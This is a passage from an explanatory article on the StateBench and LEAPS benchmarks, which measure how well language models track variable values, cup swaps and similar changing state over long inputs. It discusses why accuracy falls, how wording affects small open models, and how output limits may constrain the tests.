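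The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write the final values themselves. All four did well at the two easier levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell as the inputs grew and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. On the hardest problems, accuracy was close to zero. The paper plots these results as curves without exact scores, and it doesn't give the models' reasoning settings.

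The gap between the levels would be consistent with models answering an easier question, namely what value the text most recently gave the variable. This works at the aperiodic level because every update states the new value. It fails at the soluble level. If the variable a starts at 4 and the text then adds 3 and 2, the last value stated outright is 4, but the correct answer is 9.

Accumulated errors would produce the same gap. At the aperiodic level, each variable's final value depends on a single update, so a mistake about an earlier update usually does no harm. At the soluble level, the final value can depend on thousands of updates. The researchers measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. The median was 8% at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones. Separating the explanations would require checking whether the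 wrong answers match the last stated values, which the paper doesn't report.

Real programs contain both kinds of problem. On CruxEval, a test of how well models understand short Python programs, the same measure has one peak at very low values and another at very high ones. Looking up the latest value would therefore be enough for some programs but not for others.

### The effect of wording and training

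StateBench also presents each problem in six ways, including program code, instructions for painting cubes, and people moving between rooms. In one version, the reader enters numbers in spreadsheet cells. Another assigns "magic numbers" to words and hides the assignments among unrelated sentences, in the style of RULER, a popular test of how well models find information in long texts.

The wording had a large effect on small pretrained models. At the easiest level, they were nearly perfect on the RULER version and close to chance on the spreadsheet version of the same problems. Models with 7 billion parameters also handled longer inputs better in the RULER style. Both versions require the same updates, so a limit on the updates a model can compute doesn't explain this gap. The models may have learned a procedure that depends on familiar phrases. The paper reports this comparison only for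 open models, so it doesn't show how much the wording matters for the four commercial ones.

The paper's main results for open models use each model's best score among the six versions. Even so, no model did better than chance on the general level at any length. One of them, Olmo-3-Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters and combines attention with recurrent layers that can, in theory, track any finite state. Small recurrent models trained on StateBench itself learned the general level at the training lengths, so the hybrid probably failed because its training on ordinary text and code didn't teach it to use its recurrent layers this way.

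### Half a million tokens of cup swaps

Yen and colleagues tested a slightly older group of commercial models on longer inputs in LEAPS. Besides the cup game, the benchmark includes tasks about piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places, and about an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell in a simulated market.

| | StateBench | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra |
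| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Medium, where the model has such a setting |
| Input length | Up to 64,000 updates | 512,000 tokens |
| Result | Chance on the two harder levels at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens | Often no better than simple baselines on cups, coins and orders |

The baselines in LEAPS are simple strategies such as guessing at random. The same models were nearly perfect at finding facts in texts of this length, which agrees with the gap between the easier and harder levels of StateBench. Each task had only 50 problems, so small differences between models mean little.

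The limit on output matters more. Yen and colleagues allowed thinking models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning and told all the models not to solve the tasks with code. If each swap takes 20 tokens to describe, an input of 512,000 tokens contains about 25,600 swaps. That leaves less than one reasoning token per swap, so a model can't write out each arrangement as the models in Xin's experiment did. We therefore can't conclude from the poor scores that the models would fail if they could write out every step or run a program.

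Thinking models often did worse on LEAPS than their base models. Yen and colleagues report that these models frequently used up their output allowance without making much progress, or made assumptions that oversimplified the task. Such an assumption could amount to a substitute question written out in words. But the finding covers all of LEAPS, half of which tests pattern learning instead of state tracking, so it doesn't establish that models replaced the cup game with an easier one.

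Neither benchmark can show why the commercial models' scores decline. The cause could be a heuristic, accumulated mistakes, attention to the wrong update, or a lack of room to write, and outside researchers can't probe or patch these models to find out. Tang and colleagues could identify the removal rule because they had access to the activations and then tested the errors the rule predicted. Llama-3.1-70B's better results suggest that the rule may not apply to newer or larger models.

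The scores may also be out of date. SvelteBench, a leaderboard for programming tasks, lists GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which neither StateBench nor LEAPS tested. A newer model could score higher because it makes fewer mistakes per update or has more room to write, even if it tracks the state in the same way.
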